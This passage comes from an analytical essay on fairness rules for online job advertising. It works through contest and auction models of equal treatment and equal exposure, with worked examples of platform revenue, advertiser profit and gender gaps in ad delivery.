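| Platform revenue | 246.4 | 234.8 | 169.1 | 174.2 |

The same rule widens the gap and costs the platform money when the employer values views at 3 cents. When the employer values them at 1.5 cents, the rule narrows the gap and the platform earns more.

### Where the effect changes direction

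The result depends on whether the employer's value is above or below

√(αRp × αRr)

which is the geometric mean of the retailer's two values, 2 cents in the example. Above it, equal treatment lowers revenue and widens the gap. Below it, equal treatment raises revenue and narrows the gap. At exactly 2 cents the employer would choose to spend the same on everyone anyway, so the rule changes nothing.

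This happens because an employer spends most on users whom it and the retailer value about equally. If the retailer values a user far more than the employer does, an extra cent from the employer buys very little. If the retailer values the user far less, the employer can win most of the views cheaply and has no need to spend more. The ratio between the two values determines how close the competition is. An employer that values each user at 3 cents is close to the retailer's 4 cents for women but at three times its 1 cent for men. Without the rule, it spends more on women, so equal treatment makes it move money from women to men. An employer at 1.5 cents is closer to the retailer's value for men, so it spends more on men without the rule, and equal treatment moves money to women.

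The platform's revenue also depends on how the retailer responds to the employer. When the 3-cent employer cuts its spending on women by 12.2 cents, the retailer, which already gets most of the women's views, faces less competition and cuts its own by 2.7 cents. The employer also spends 5 cents more on men, but the retailer is far behind for men's views, so it cuts its spending there by 1.7 cents. The platform therefore loses 14.9 cents on women and gains only 3.3 on men. When the 1.5-cent employer spends an extra 4 cents on women, the retailer spends another 3 cents to keep its lead.

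Equal treatment never closes the gap between men and women in this model. The employer's share of views in a group is √(x/αR). Under the rule, x is the same for both groups, so the employer's share among men is always √(αRp/αRr) times its share among women. In the example, this ratio is 2 under the rule, whatever the employer's value. Without the rule, it is 1.75 for the 3-cent employer and 2.2 for the 1.5-cent employer.

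The rule also slightly reduces the total number of people who see the job advertisement, on either side of the threshold. The 3-cent employer's views fall from 117.9 to 117.4 and the 1.5-cent employer's from 87.3 to 87.1. Even when women gain views, men lose slightly more.

The rule hurts different parties in the two cases. With the 3-cent employer, both advertisers gain because they compete less. The employer's profit rises from 223.9 to 229.7 cents and the retailer's from 136.9 to 152.9, while the platform and the women who miss the advertisement lose. With the 1.5-cent employer, the platform gains 5 cents, while the retailer loses about 8.5 cents and the employer about 2.

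Yuan and colleagues emphasise the harmful case. In the abstract of the published version of *Is Fair Advertising Good for Platforms?*, they warn that equal treatment may weaken competition and worsen disparities "in some cases". INFORMS's press release, *New Research Finds That an 'Equal Treatment' Approach to Economic Opportunity Advertising Can Backfire* (2026), covers the cases in which the rule does harm but not those in which it helps. The mathematics does not make either case more likely, and nobody has measured how many real employers fall on each side of the threshold.

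The effects may also be small, because a retailer that values women four times as much as men is an extreme case. Lambrecht and Tucker found that Facebook's suggested bids were only about 5 cents higher for women, against a typical bid of 45 cents. If the retailer's values are 50 cents for women and 45 for men, and the employer's value is 49, equal treatment widens the gap from 2.63 to 2.68 percentage points and costs the platform about 0.002 per cent of its revenue. Suggested bids are averages over many advertisers, so some employers will face retailers whose values for women and men differ much more. The rule can do much harm or much good only where those two values are far apart.

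### A contest is not an auction

Advertising platforms auction each view separately rather than dividing views in proportion to spending. If the example were a second-price auction, the retailer would bid 4 cents for each woman and 1 cent for each man, and the employer would bid 3 cents for each person. The retailer would win all the women at 3 cents each, the employer would win all the men at 1 cent each, and the platform would earn 400 cents.

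An equal treatment rule would change nothing here, because an employer that values everyone equally already bids the same for everyone. The gap would stay at 100 percentage points and revenue at 400 cents. The harm that Yuan and colleagues found depends on the employer wanting to spend more on women because the retailer competes harder for them. A bidder in a simple second-price auction has no such reason to react to its rivals.

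The model also treats equal bids and equal spending as the same thing, but they differ in an auction. INFORMS describes equal treatment as a ban on targeting by demographic group, and the published abstract describes it as bidding equally for all groups, but the equations require equal spending per user. An example from Celis and colleagues shows the difference. Two advertisers each have $30 and bid $1 a view. One wants to reach only women, the other wants to reach everybody, and the platform breaks ties at random. After 20 men and 20 women have visited, the second advertiser has won all the men and half the women, so it has spent $20 on men and $10 on women despite bidding the same for both, and its budget has run out.

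To follow the rule as modelled, an employer would have to run separate campaigns for women and men, with budgets proportional to the size of each group. Facebook rejected such campaigns when Lambrecht and Tucker tried to run them. A ban on targeting by sex, like those Meta and Google adopted, does not make an employer's spending per user equal for women and men.

Still, a contest describes some advertising markets reasonably well. *Algorithmic Methods for Sponsored Search Advertising* (2008) considers two extreme cases for a single advertising slot. If advertisers have unlimited budgets and differ only in their bids, the obvious method is to give the highest bidder every click. If they have fixed budgets and will pay any price per click, a natural method is to divide the clicks in proportion to budget and charge everyone the same price. This second method gives exactly the same shares as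 the model. Automatic bidding on a fixed budget is closer to the second case than a textbook auction is.

The move to first-price auctions, in which the winner pays its own bid, also makes the model more relevant. *Contextual Standard Auctions with Budgets* (2021) describes these auctions as the preferred way to sell internet advertising slots in recent years. Bidders in them want to bid just enough to win, so their best bids depend on what rivals are likely to offer. An employer free to vary its bids would tend to bid more for women than for men, because rivals bid more for women. A rule requiring a single bid would then change the employer's behaviour, and it could well bid less for women than before. The size of the effect would depend on how rival bids vary, which the model does not specify.

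### Limited budgets

Neither advertiser in the model has a budget limit, so each spends as much as is profitable. Real campaigns nearly always have a cap. Platforms often keep an advertiser within its cap by multiplying all its bids by the same fraction. *Pacing Equilibrium in First-Price Auction Markets* (Conitzer, Kroer and colleagues, 2018) calls this fraction a pacing multiplier. An advertiser with a multiplier of one half bids as if every view were worth half as much to it.

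A spending cap has the same effect in the contest. Without a rule or a cap, the employer that values views at 3 cents spends 129.7 cents. If it has only 65.75 cents, it spends 29.75 on women and 36 on men, exactly as the 1.5-cent employer does, because the cap makes it bid as if each view were worth half as much to it. Equal treatment then moves money towards women. The gap narrows from 33 to 29 points, and revenue rises from 169.1 to 172 cents.

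For any employer in the example that values views at more than 2 cents, the switch comes at a budget of 88.9 cents. Below that, the rule helps women and the platform, however much the employer values its views. Many employers and small colleges advertise on tight budgets, so the harmful case may be rarer than a model without budget limits suggests. The retailer may also have a budget cap, which has the opposite effect. It scales down both of the retailer's values, so an employer with a lower valuation will already prefer to spend more on women, and the rule would take that extra spending away.

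### More than two advertisers

Real auctions have more than two bidders. *Bidding Strategies with Gender Nondiscrimination Constraints for Online Ad Auctions* (Nasr and Tschantz, 2019) reports that up to ten advertisers bid for a slot during a month of monitoring popular websites.

Adding a second retailer to the example reverses the result. Suppose two retailers each value women at 4 cents and men at 1 cent, and the employer still values everybody at 3 cents. Without a rule, the employer gets 20 per cent of women's views and 71 per cent of men's. It spends less on each woman than on each man, because two strong rivals have made women's views too expensive to be worth a higher bid. The rule therefore raises its spending on women. The gap between the two shares narrows from 51 to 46 percentage points, and revenue rises from 325.7 to 332.4 cents.

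With two such retailers, the threshold rises from 2 cents to about 3.4 cents. The formula √(αRp × αRr) therefore holds only with a single rival. An employer who faces several strong rivals for women is more likely to be in the range where the rule helps.

The result is less favourable for the platform in second-price auctions. Hummel and McAfee considered auctions in which only some bidders can target and all bidders' values come from the same distribution. Revenue rises each time another bidder becomes able to target, as long as at least two still cannot. So if a ban already covers two employers in an auction, extending it to a third would lower the platform's revenue. The loss comes from employers bidding an average value for every user, not from retailers lowering their bids.

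### Different click rates

In the model, the employer values every view equally, which amounts to assuming that women and men are equally likely to respond to the advertisement. In practice, platforms weight each bid by the predicted chance that the user will respond.

Suppose the platform predicts that women are half as likely as men to click on the job advertisement. A view by a man is still worth 3 cents to the employer, but a view by a woman is now worth only 1.5 cents. Without a rule, the employer gets 27 per cent of women's views and 75 per cent of men's, a gap of 48 points. If the employer must spend the same on every user, the gap narrows to 35 points and the platform's revenue rises from 184.1 to 209.3 cents. Equal treatment does far more good here than in the original example because it cancels the effect of the click predictions as well as changing how the employer responds to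 the retailer.

It does so only if the rule covers the final bid, after the platform has applied its predictions, and not just the employer's stated maximum bid.

Predictions can also favour women. Women clicked about 1.27 times as often as men on the careers advertisement that Lambrecht and Tucker tested. With that ratio in the original example, the threshold falls from 2 cents to about 1.1 cents, measured by what a view by a man is worth to the employer. More employers would then choose to spend extra to reach women, and equal treatment would stop them.

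## When the platform must also equalise exposure

Equal treatment alone never closes the gap in this model, because the retailer can still spend more on women than on men. Yuan and colleagues therefore add a duty for the platform and call the combined rule Equal Exposure with Equal Treatment. The employer must still spend the same on every user, but if it gets a smaller share of women's views than of men's, the platform must top up the employer's budget for women until the shares match.

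The top-up counts in the contest like the employer's own money, and the employer does not repay it. Both advertisers know the rule when they decide what to spend. In equilibrium the platform never has to provide the top-up, because the retailer changes its spending in response to the promise alone.

### How the promise works

Suppose the 3-cent employer from the earlier example competes with a retailer that values women at 4 cents and men at 1, and there are 100 users of each sex. Under equal treatment the employer spends 61 cents on each sex, while the retailer spends 95 cents on women and 17 on men. The employer gets 78 per cent of men's views, so the platform must also give it 78 per cent of women's views. Against the retailer's 95 cents, that takes a top-up of 282 cents, which is more than the 235 cents the two advertisers together pay the platform.

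The retailer now gets 22 per cent of women's views for its 95 cents, and it would get the same share if it spent twice or half as much on women. If it doubled its spending, the platform would double the money behind the employer's advertisement, and if it halved its spending, the platform would reduce its top-up.

The algebra is short. Let the employer spend x on each user, and let the retailer spend yw on each woman and ym on each man. The top-up per woman, t, must satisfy

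(x + t)/(x + t + yw) = x/(x + ym)

which gives

t = x × (yw − ym)/ym

The retailer's share of women's views is then ym/(x + ym). This share does not depend on yw, the retailer's spending on women, so the retailer cuts yw until it equals ym. It stops there because the top-up is then zero and a cent spent on women again wins views worth more than a cent.

Both advertisers now spend the same on everybody, so the separate contests for women and men have become one. The retailer gets an equal share of each group and values the average view at

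ᾱ = (Np × αRp + Nr × αRr)/(Np + Nr)

or 2.5 cents in the example. The employer's share of each group is αE/(αE + ᾱ), and the platform earns αE × ᾱ/(αE + ᾱ) per user. That comes to 54.5 per cent of the views and 272.7 cents of revenue, 10.7 per cent more than the 246.4 cents the platform earns with no rule.

The extra money comes from competition for men's views. Compared with no rule, the retailer cuts its spending on women from 98 cents to 62 and raises its spending on men from 19 cents to 62. Those 62 cents buy 45 views by men, worth 45 cents, so the retailer loses money on men. It accepts the loss because its share of women's views now depends on what it spends on men.

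Under equal exposure, an employer that could divide its budget freely could spend nothing on women and let the platform make up the difference. If the retailer spent as it does with no rule, an employer that spent 87 cents on men and nothing on women would get 82 per cent of each group. In the abstract of their August 2021 working paper, Yuan and colleagues described equal exposure by itself, with the platform raising the employer's bid for women or giving away views. The published version combines it with equal treatment, which prevents this.

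### Gains and losses in the example

The table compares the combined rule with the two earlier cases for the employer that values each view at 3 cents and the employer that values it at 1.5 cents. Amounts of money are in cents.

| | αE = 3, no rule | αE = 3, equal treatment | αE = 3, combined rule | αE = 1.5, no rule | αE = 1.5, equal treatment | αE = 1.5, combined rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
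| Employer's share of women's views | 43% | 39% | 54.5% | 27% | 29% | 37.5% |
| Employer's share of men's views | 75% | 78% | 54.5% | 60% | 58% | 37.5% |
| Employer's total views | 117.9 | 117.4 | 109.1 | 87.3 | 87.1 | 75.0 |
| Platform revenue | 246.4 | 234.8 | 272.7 | 169.1 | 174.2 | 187.5 |
| Employer's profit | 223.9 | 229.7 | 178.5 | 65.2 | 63.2 | 42.2 |
| Retailer's profit | 136.9 | 152.9 | 103.3 | 227.6 | 219.0 | 195.3 |

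The combined rule closes the gap for both employers, and the platform earns more than it does under either alternative. Both advertisers do worse. The 3-cent employer spends 15 per cent more than it would with no rule and gets 7 per cent fewer views, so each view costs it 24 per cent more.

Together the advertisers lose 79 cents and the platform gains 26, a net loss of 53 cents. The loss arises because each advertiser now wins more of the views that it could previously leave to the other. The retailer shows more advertisements to men, who are worth little to it, and fewer to women. The model does not count any benefit to women from seeing more job advertisements, which is the purpose of the rule.

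### Why revenue never falls

The result does not depend on the numbers in the example. With no rule, the platform earns αE × αR/(αE + αR) from a user whom the retailer values at αR. This amount grows with αR, but each extra cent of value adds less than the one before, so the function is concave. A concave function's value at the average is never less than the average of its values. With a 3-cent employer, for example, a user worth 1 cent to the retailer brings in 0.75 cents and one worth 4 cents brings in 1.71, an average of 1.23, while a user worth the average, 2.5 cents, brings in 1.36.

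Yuan and colleagues give the exact gain over no rule, which is

αE² × Np × Nr × (αRp − αRr)² ÷ [(Np + Nr) × (αE + ᾱ) × (αE + αRp) × (αE + αRr)]

Every term is positive unless the retailer values women and men equally, in which case the gain is zero. Because the difference between those two values is squared, the gain is tiny when they are close. Lambrecht and Tucker's bid data suggest values of 50 cents for women and 45 for men. With those values and an employer at 49, the combined rule removes a gap of 2.6 percentage points and raises revenue by 0.07 per cent. Each advertiser loses only about 0.2 per cent of its profit, so closing a small gap costs little.

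The platform also usually prefers the combined rule to equal treatment. When the groups are the same size, equal treatment can bring in more only if the retailer values a view by a woman more than about seven times as much as a view by a man, and the employer values a view only slightly more than the retailer values one by a man.

### Both advertisers always lose

The published formulas also show what the combined rule does to the advertisers. With no rule, an employer that wins a share s of a group's views earns a profit of αE × s² per user, because its spending works out as αE × s × (1 − s). Written in terms of the retailer's value, that profit is

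αE³/(αE + αR)²

and the retailer's is

αR³/(αE + αR)²

Under the combined rule, the same formulas hold with ᾱ in place of αR. Both functions are convex, so the value at the average is lower than the average of the values. Merging the two contests therefore lowers both the employer's and the retailer's profits whenever the retailer values the groups differently. The group sizes and the employer's value affect only the size of the losses.

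The employer's total audience also shrinks, because its share of views, αE/(αE + αR), is likewise convex in the retailer's value. In the example, women see 11.7 more job advertisements and men see 20.5 fewer, so the employer loses 1.75 views by men for each view it gains by women. With groups of equal size, this ratio is always the employer's original share among men divided by its original share among women, so correcting a large gap removes many more views than it adds.

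In the paper's appendix, Yuan and colleagues prove that regular users see fewer of the employer's advertisements under the combined rule than with no rule. The line that sums up the proof has the inequality reversed by mistake, as if both groups gained. The next step, which finds that the total number of views falls, relies on the correct sign.

When an employer's budget is fixed, the combined rule reduces its audience rather than raising its spending. If the 3-cent employer has only 65.75 cents, it gets 87.3 views with no rule and 72.5 under the combined rule, a drop of 17 per cent. The platform still earns 7 per cent more, and all of the increase comes from the retailer.

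### "Everyone Benefits"

Yuan, Aseri and Mukhopadhyay's article went online in November 2025, four years after the working paper, and Marketing Science (2026) printed it in a special section on diversity, equity and inclusion. The press release from INFORMS, the journal's publisher, was subheaded "But With 'Equal Exposure' Spending Policy Modifications, Everyone Benefits".

In the model, the platform and the women benefit, but the employer, the retailer and the men who see fewer job advertisements do not. The release is mostly accurate in explaining that the rule stops advertisers from avoiding each other by concentrating on different groups, and that they spend more as a result. But the extra spending is a cost to advertisers, and the release doesn't cover their profits. Mukhopadhyay's remark in the release that this is "a rare case where fairness and profit objectives are aligned" is true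 only of the platform's profit.

In a more careful account from Yuan's own university, Turner reported that the rule prompts advertisers to pay more, which may raise their costs, and that the effect on consumers depends on whether the goal is more viewers in total or more viewers from a particular group. The example supports this, as the total falls from 117.9 to 109.1 while the women's share rises from 43 to 54.5 per cent.

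Yuan and colleagues are cautious too in the published abstract of *Is Fair Advertising Good for Platforms?*, writing that the policy "may also increase ad platform revenue". Their caution is sensible because the gain depends on assumptions that often don't hold in real markets.

### If the retailer does not believe the promise, or does not know about it

The rule earns the platform more money only if the retailer expects the top-up and plans around it. Contest theory has a parallel in *Optimal tie-breaking rules* (2023), which studies contests between a stronger and a weaker player that can end in a tie. Total effort is highest when the organiser commits in advance to breaking ties in favour of the weaker player, because a closer contest makes both try harder.

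The same logic suggests that a platform could earn slightly more without any fairness rule if it could multiply the employer's spending by any factor, set separately for women and men. Total spending on a user is then (αE + αR) × s × (1 − s), which is highest when each advertiser gets half the views. In the example, the platform would count the employer's money at 4/3 of its value for women and 1/3 for men. It would earn 275 cents, and the job advertisement would get exactly half of each group. With one employer and one retailer, the most profitable policy therefore also gives equal exposure, but the employer's total audience drops to 100 views.

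A platform has reason to hesitate before carrying out the promise, because a retailer that paid 95 cents for 22 views by women, worth 87 cents to it, might take its next campaign elsewhere. The model leaves out this risk because it has only one platform. In the contest, the top-up costs the platform no cash, since the retailer has already spent its money when the platform shares out the views.

The retailer's ignorance of the rule has a larger effect. If the retailer treats the top-up as money from another rival, and does not realise that its spending on men affects its share of women, it responds to the employer in the usual way. The employer's share of a group is then √(z/αR), where z is the total spending per user on its advertisement, including the top-up. For the shares to match, z must be four times as large for women as for men, so the platform has to add 3 cents to every cent that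 the employer spends on women.

An employer that understands this, competing with a retailer that does not, spends 56 cents on each sex and gets 75 per cent of both. The employer's profit rises from 223.9 cents to 337.5, while the retailer's falls from 136.9 to about 31. The platform's revenue falls by 16 per cent, from 246.4 cents to about 206, or to about 198 if the employer does not allow for the rule either.

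A real retailer using automatic bidding software might find fairly quickly that it can cut spending on women without losing views, provided the platform adjusts the top-up quickly. It would have more trouble finding out that it should spend more on men. A shop that sells only women's clothes would have to pay to show dresses to men who never buy them, because if it spent nothing on men, it would lose all its views by women to the employer.

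### Several retailers or several employers

*Incentive Design in Competitive Resource Allocation* (2026) models the same contest with any number of players. Solving this larger contest under the combined rule shows how much the result depends on having a single retailer.

With two retailers, each can take women's views from the other by spending more on women, though not from the employer, because the platform will restore the employer's share. Both therefore keep spending heavily on women, and the platform actually has to provide the top-up. The incentive to spend on men also weakens. When one retailer spends more on men, it increases the share of women's views left for both, so each has some reason to leave that expense to the other.

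The amounts in the table, in cents, are for a case where every retailer values reaching a woman at 4 and a man at 1, the employer values reaching anyone at 3, and all of them understand the rule.

| Number of retailers | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employer's share of women's views, no rule | 43% | 20% | 8% | 0% |
| Employer's share of men's views, no rule | 75% | 71% | 70% | 69% |
| Employer's share of each group, combined rule | 54.5% | 45.5% | 50% | 53% |
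| Top-up from the platform | 0 | 16.5 | 58.3 | 84.1 |
| Platform revenue, no rule | 246.4 | 325.7 | 366.9 | 392.3 |
| Platform revenue, combined rule | 272.7 | 347.1 | 358.3 | 357.1 |
| Employer's profit, no rule | 223.9 | 165.1 | 148.8 | 143.8 |
| Employer's profit, combined rule | 178.5 | 124.0 | 150.0 | 168.2 |

The platform still gains 6.6 per cent with two retailers, but it loses 2.3 per cent with three and 9 per cent with four. The employer is slightly better off with three retailers and much better off with four, and in both cases it reaches more people in total than with no rule. The retailers lose in every column.

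The rule helps women most when many retailers compete to advertise to them, but it also costs the platform money in those markets. With four retailers, the job advertisement reaches no women without the rule and 53 per cent of them with it. Platforms sell most of their advertising in markets with several retailers, so the claim that fairness rules pay for themselves is weakest in the most realistic cases.

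Adding employers has a similar effect. With two 3-cent employers and one retailer, the retailer stops competing for men when there is no rule, because the employers' bids make men too expensive. The combined rule then raises revenue by only 1.8 per cent, from 368.2 to 375 cents. With three employers, it lowers revenue from 440 to 428.6 cents. The concavity argument fails here because the retailer's low value for men does not affect revenue once it has stopped competing for them.

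Research on real advertising markets also gives reason to doubt that pooling users usually raises revenue. *Context information increases revenue in ad auctions* (2020) examined a policy change that gave buyers more information about the sites where their advertisements would run. Most sites earned more afterwards, and the number of buyers for each site hardly changed. Tunuguntla, Mela and Pratt (2026), in *Designing Ad Auctions with Targeting Information*, note that most empirical studies find that richer targeting information raises prices and publishers' revenue. These findings bear on the combined rule indirectly, because the rule leaves the retailer free to target but makes it spend as if it could not.

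Tunuguntla and colleagues propose another way to keep competition strong. Each advertiser submits a separate bid for every kind of user, and the platform does not reveal which kind has arrived. In a simulation based on bids from a large online retailer's advertising business, this raised the platform's revenue by 91 per cent and advertisers' gains by 62 per cent compared with the usual auction. The design is not meant to balance audiences, but these results suggest that platforms can strengthen competition without making advertisers worse off.

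*Advertising Platforms and Privacy* models limits on targeting adopted for privacy reasons and finds that their effect on the platform depends on whether advertising rates respond to them. If rates do not respond, the platform is better off without the limits.

### The same promise in an auction

In a second-price auction, the combined rule can produce a very different result. Without it, the 3-cent employer wins all the men, the retailer wins all the women, and the platform earns 400 cents. Under the combined rule, the platform must top up the employer's bid for every woman to above 4 cents, so that the employer wins all the women too. If the employer pays its full 3 cents for each woman, revenue stays at 400 cents and only the retailer loses, with its profit falling from 100 cents to zero.

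If the employer's value falls to 1.5 cents, it still wins all the men at 1 cent each when there is no rule, and revenue is 250 cents. Under the combined rule, if the retailer lets the employer have the men, the platform gives the employer the women too. If the retailer outbids the employer for everyone, it loses half a cent on each man but makes 2.5 cents on each woman. A retailer that knows the rule therefore buys everyone, the platform earns 300 cents, and nobody sees the job advertisement.

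This gives both sexes zero exposure, which meets the equal exposure rule, and it raises the platform's revenue by a fifth. Critics of equality rules call this levelling down, meaning that the better-served group loses and the other group gains nothing. In the contest, women always gain something, because an advertiser that spends any money gets some of the views. A platform that adopted the rule in an auction would also need to set a minimum level of exposure.

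### Knowing which users are women

The platform can equalise exposure only if it knows, or can estimate, who belongs to each group. The model assumes that there are two groups and that the platform knows exactly which users belong to each. Meta's *Toward fairness in personalized ads* (2023) describes a system that tries to reduce differences in delivery between demographic groups. The system has to estimate race because users do not report it.

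The platform must also know which advertisements the rule covers. Upturn (2025), an American group that campaigns on technology and civil rights, points out that Meta applies its system only to advertisements that advertisers declare as housing, employment or credit, and that the system addresses only race and gender. If the combined rule works as the model predicts, the 3-cent employer loses a fifth of its profit by declaring its advertisement, so it has an incentive not to.

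Equalising exposure between two broad groups can also leave the worst gaps in place. Lambrecht and Tucker found that the extra cost of reaching women was concentrated among those aged 25 to 44. If half the women on a platform are in that age range, an employer could reach 54.5 per cent of all women by reaching 29 per cent of that group and 80 per cent of the rest. This would satisfy a rule that compared only women with men.

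## Two designs for balanced delivery: changing the auction and changing the bids

In the contest model, the platform gets a balanced audience by making a promise and waiting for the retailer to react. Celis and colleagues and Nasr and Tschantz instead worked out directly who should win each auction. In the design by Celis and colleagues, the platform changes its rule for picking the winner and loses a little revenue. In the design by Nasr and Tschantz, the auction stays the same and the employer changes its bids, which costs the employer money and often earns the platform more.

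### Virtual values

A plain second-price auction can leave the platform with much less than the winner was willing to pay. If a retailer would pay 18 cents for a slot and the next bid is 5 cents, the slot sells for 5 cents. A minimum price helps, but the platform loses sales if it sets the minimum too high. In 1981 the economist Roger Myerson worked out how best to balance the two, and Celis and colleagues build on his result.

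The platform studies each advertiser's past bids and converts every new bid, v, into a "virtual value":

virtual value = v − (1 − F(v))/f(v)

Here F(v) is the fraction of the advertiser's bids that fall below v, and f(v) measures how common bids close to v are. The platform makes the deduction because accepting a bid of v means also letting the same advertiser pay as little as v when it bids more. Averaged over many auctions, the platform's revenue equals the winners' virtual value, so it earns the most by giving each slot to the advertiser with the highest virtual value, provided that virtual values rise with bids. The winner pays the lowest bid that would still have won, so advertisers have no reason to bid more or less than the slot is worth to them.

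Suppose a retailer's bids for women are spread evenly between 10 and 20 cents, and its bids for men between 5 and 10 cents. The formula gives it a virtual value of 2v − 20 for a woman, spread evenly from 0 to 20, and 2v − 10 for a man, spread evenly from 0 to 10. An employer values every view at 5 cents. The platform knows this and can charge the full amount, so the employer's virtual value is also 5.

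If 100 women and 100 men open the app, the retailer wins the ad slot for a woman only when 2v − 20 is more than 5, so it must bid above 12.5 cents. It wins 75 of the women's slots at 12.5 cents each, and the employer gets the other 25 at 5 cents each. The platform turns down a 12-cent bid and accepts 5 cents because taking the 12 would mean charging the retailer less for all the other women too. For men, the retailer has to bid more than 7.5 cents, and each advertiser wins 50 slots.

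The employer has reached 25 per cent of the women and 50 per cent of the men.

### A fixed shift for each group

Celis and colleagues let the platform set a lower and an upper limit on each group's share of an advertisement's audience. The platform can apply the limits to job advertisements but not to those for clothes shops. Setting both limits to the group's share of eligible users produces equal exposure. An employer can still bid more for some women than for others, such as those already looking for work.

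They proved that the most profitable auction within these limits adds a fixed number, called a shift, to each advertiser's virtual value for each group, then gives the slot to the advertiser with the highest total. The shift depends on the advertiser and the group but not on the bid, so a higher bid never hurts an advertiser's chances and bidding honestly remains the best strategy.

In the example, the employer needs a positive shift for women and an equal negative one for men. With a shift of s, it wins (5 + s)/20 of the women and (5 − s)/10 of the men. The two shares match when

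5 + s = 10 − 2s

so s is 1.67. The employer's advertisement now counts as 6.67 in an auction for a woman and 3.33 in an auction for a man, and it reaches a third of each group.

| | No limits | Balanced audience |
|---|---|---|
| Women the employer reaches | 25 | 33.3 |
| Men the employer reaches | 50 | 33.3 |
| Retailer's price for a woman | 12.5 cents | 13.3 cents |
| Retailer's price for a man | 7.5 cents | 6.7 cents |
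| Platform revenue | $16.88 | $16.67 |
| Retailer's profit | $3.44 | $3.33 |

The platform loses 21 cents, or 1.2 per cent of its revenue, and the retailer loses 10 cents. The employer pays full value for every view, so its profit is zero either way, but its audience shrinks from 75 people to about 67. The limits apply to proportions, not totals, so an advertisement that nobody sees would also satisfy them (levelling down). Keeping the employer's audience at 75 would cost the platform slightly more.

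The two shifts are the same size only because the two groups are the same size. With 50 women and 150 men, the shifts become +3 and −1, and the employer reaches 40 per cent of each group. The smaller group gets the larger shift because moving one view changes its share by more. The common share is also closer to the larger group's original share. The platform loses 1.3 per cent in this example.

### Why small shifts cost little

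A shift changes the winner only where the two advertisements were worth nearly the same to the platform. In the example with equal groups, the employer gains the 8.3 women for whom the retailer's virtual value was between 5 and 6.67, and loses the 16.7 men for whom it was between 3.33 and 5. Only 25 of the 200 auctions have a different winner, and each of those changes costs the platform 0.83 cents on average, while the average slot earns 8.4 cents. The loss grows with the square of the shift, so closing half the gap would cost a quarter as much.

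Closing a large gap in delivery can therefore cost the platform little. Celis and colleagues give an example in which an employer bids 100 cents for everyone and a retailer bids 101 for women and 99 for men. The retailer's advertisement then reaches all the women and the employer's reaches all the men. Splitting both groups evenly between the two advertisers lowers the total of the winning bids by about half a per cent. Facebook's suggested bids for women and men differ only slightly, which suggests that many real skews may be of this kind. The cost rises when a retailer values one group far more than other advertisers do.

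The platform always loses revenue in this design, whereas in the contest model it gained, because the two start from different baselines. Celis and colleagues start from the auction that already earns the most, so any limit can only reduce revenue, but the contest earned less than it could have. A platform that runs a plain second-price auction also starts below the maximum. In the example, the retailer would outbid the employer for everybody and pay 5 cents each time, $10 in all. The balanced design earns $16.67, though the increase comes from the minimum prices and not from the balance.

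### Computing the shifts

With thousands of advertisers, the platform cannot solve for the shifts by hand. Adjusting them a little at a time and keeping the changes that raise revenue is not guaranteed to find the best shifts, because revenue is not a concave function of them.

Celis and colleagues get around this by searching over audiences instead. If a platform runs one auction design on a random half of users and a second design on the rest, the resulting audience and revenue are the averages of what the two designs would produce separately. The best design for that average audience must earn at least as much as this mixture, so the highest achievable revenue is a concave function of the audiences, and a step-by-step search can find its maximum.

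The algorithm first picks a target audience for each advertisement and finds the shifts that produce those audiences. Only one set of shifts does so once one advertiser's shift is fixed at zero. The algorithm then estimates how revenue would change if each audience grew slightly and adjusts the targets in the direction that raises revenue. If the new targets fall outside the limits, it moves them back inside, then repeats the process. Halving the acceptable error takes about four times as many rounds.

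The guarantee requires every advertiser to have some chance of winning users from every group. Celis and colleagues expect this to hold in any real setting, but their introductory example includes a retailer that bids only for women. The proven upper limit on the number of steps also grows faster than the seventh power of the number of advertisers, so it gives a platform with many bidders little assurance, although the method may take far fewer steps in practice.

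### The test on Yahoo's bids

To estimate the cost on real bids, Celis and colleagues used a public dataset of about 20 million bids that 10,475 advertisers placed on Yahoo's 1,000 most popular search keywords between June 2002 and June 2003. The dataset has no information about the people who searched, so they treated each pair of keywords as two groups of users. They used only pairs in which at least two advertisers bid on both keywords. An advertiser that won mostly on one keyword was like an employer whose advertisements reached mostly men.

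They found 14,380 such pairs and kept the 3,282 in which some advertiser got less than 30 per cent of its audience from one of the two keywords. They then raised the lower limit in steps from zero to 50 per cent, at which point every advertiser had to win equally often on both. Even then, the platform lost less than 5 per cent of its revenue on average. Sets of three to six keywords gave similar results.

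The test was stricter than a real rule would be in one way, because it made every advertiser balance its audience, not only those advertising jobs, homes or loans. It was more lenient in another, because it left out advertisers that won a keyword less than 5 per cent of the time, the ones rivals have almost shut out. The bids are also more than twenty years old and come from a search engine, where advertisers bid on words rather than people. The 5 per cent cost found in the test supports the idea that balance can be cheap, but it does not measure what balance would cost Facebook.

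Celis and colleagues also report that advertisers reached about as many people as before. They added up each advertiser's wins across both keywords, and the distribution of these totals shifted by less than 5 per cent. This measure lets gains on one keyword cancel losses on the other, and it can hide a real loss for a small advertiser. In the worked example the shift is only 4.2 per cent, but the employer's audience falls by 11 per cent.

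They list some practical gaps. The model assumes a fixed set of advertisers, but campaigns begin and end at different times. A platform that wanted balance by sex, race and age together would need a separate limit for every combination. An advertiser could also get round the rule by designing an advertisement that only men would want to click on, then showing it to equal numbers of men and women.

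### Balancing the audience through bids

Nasr and Tschantz began with an earlier experiment on Google's advertising, which found that an advertisement for the Barrett Group, a coaching firm for people seeking well-paid jobs, went more often to simulated male users than to simulated female users. Google suggested that other advertisers might have outbid the firm for women. If so, an employer that wanted a balanced audience had no tool for getting one.

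They doubted that platforms would rebuild their auctions for the sake of a few advertisers, so they designed a bidding method that an advertiser could use alone. It works with two kinds of target. One, K-parity, requires that the numbers of men and women shown the advertisement never differ by more than K. An employer that met this target would pass an audit on any day, and its delivery would still be balanced if it stopped the campaign early. Because K-parity compares numbers of people rather than shares of each group, it matches equal exposure only when the groups are the same size.

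The other target borrows from the four-fifths rule, which American regulators use to judge hiring. Under that rule, women's success rate should be at least four-fifths of men's, and the reverse. Nasr and Tschantz apply the same idea to the share of each group that sees the advertisement, and add a small allowance so that the first few views don't break the rule. For men the condition is

r × (women's share of users) × (men reached) ≤ (men's share of users) × (women reached) + K

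and the same condition applies with the sexes swapped. With equal numbers of men and women online, r at 0.8 and K at 5, an employer that has reached 100 women may reach up to 137 men. After 1,000 women the ceiling is 1,262 men, close to the pure ratio of 1.25.

### Bidding below and above value

Under such a limit, it is unwise for an employer to bid its true value every time. Nasr and Tschantz illustrate this with an employer that values every view at 20 and must keep its numbers of views by women and by men within one of each other. Its rivals value a view by a woman at 21 and a view by a man at 5.

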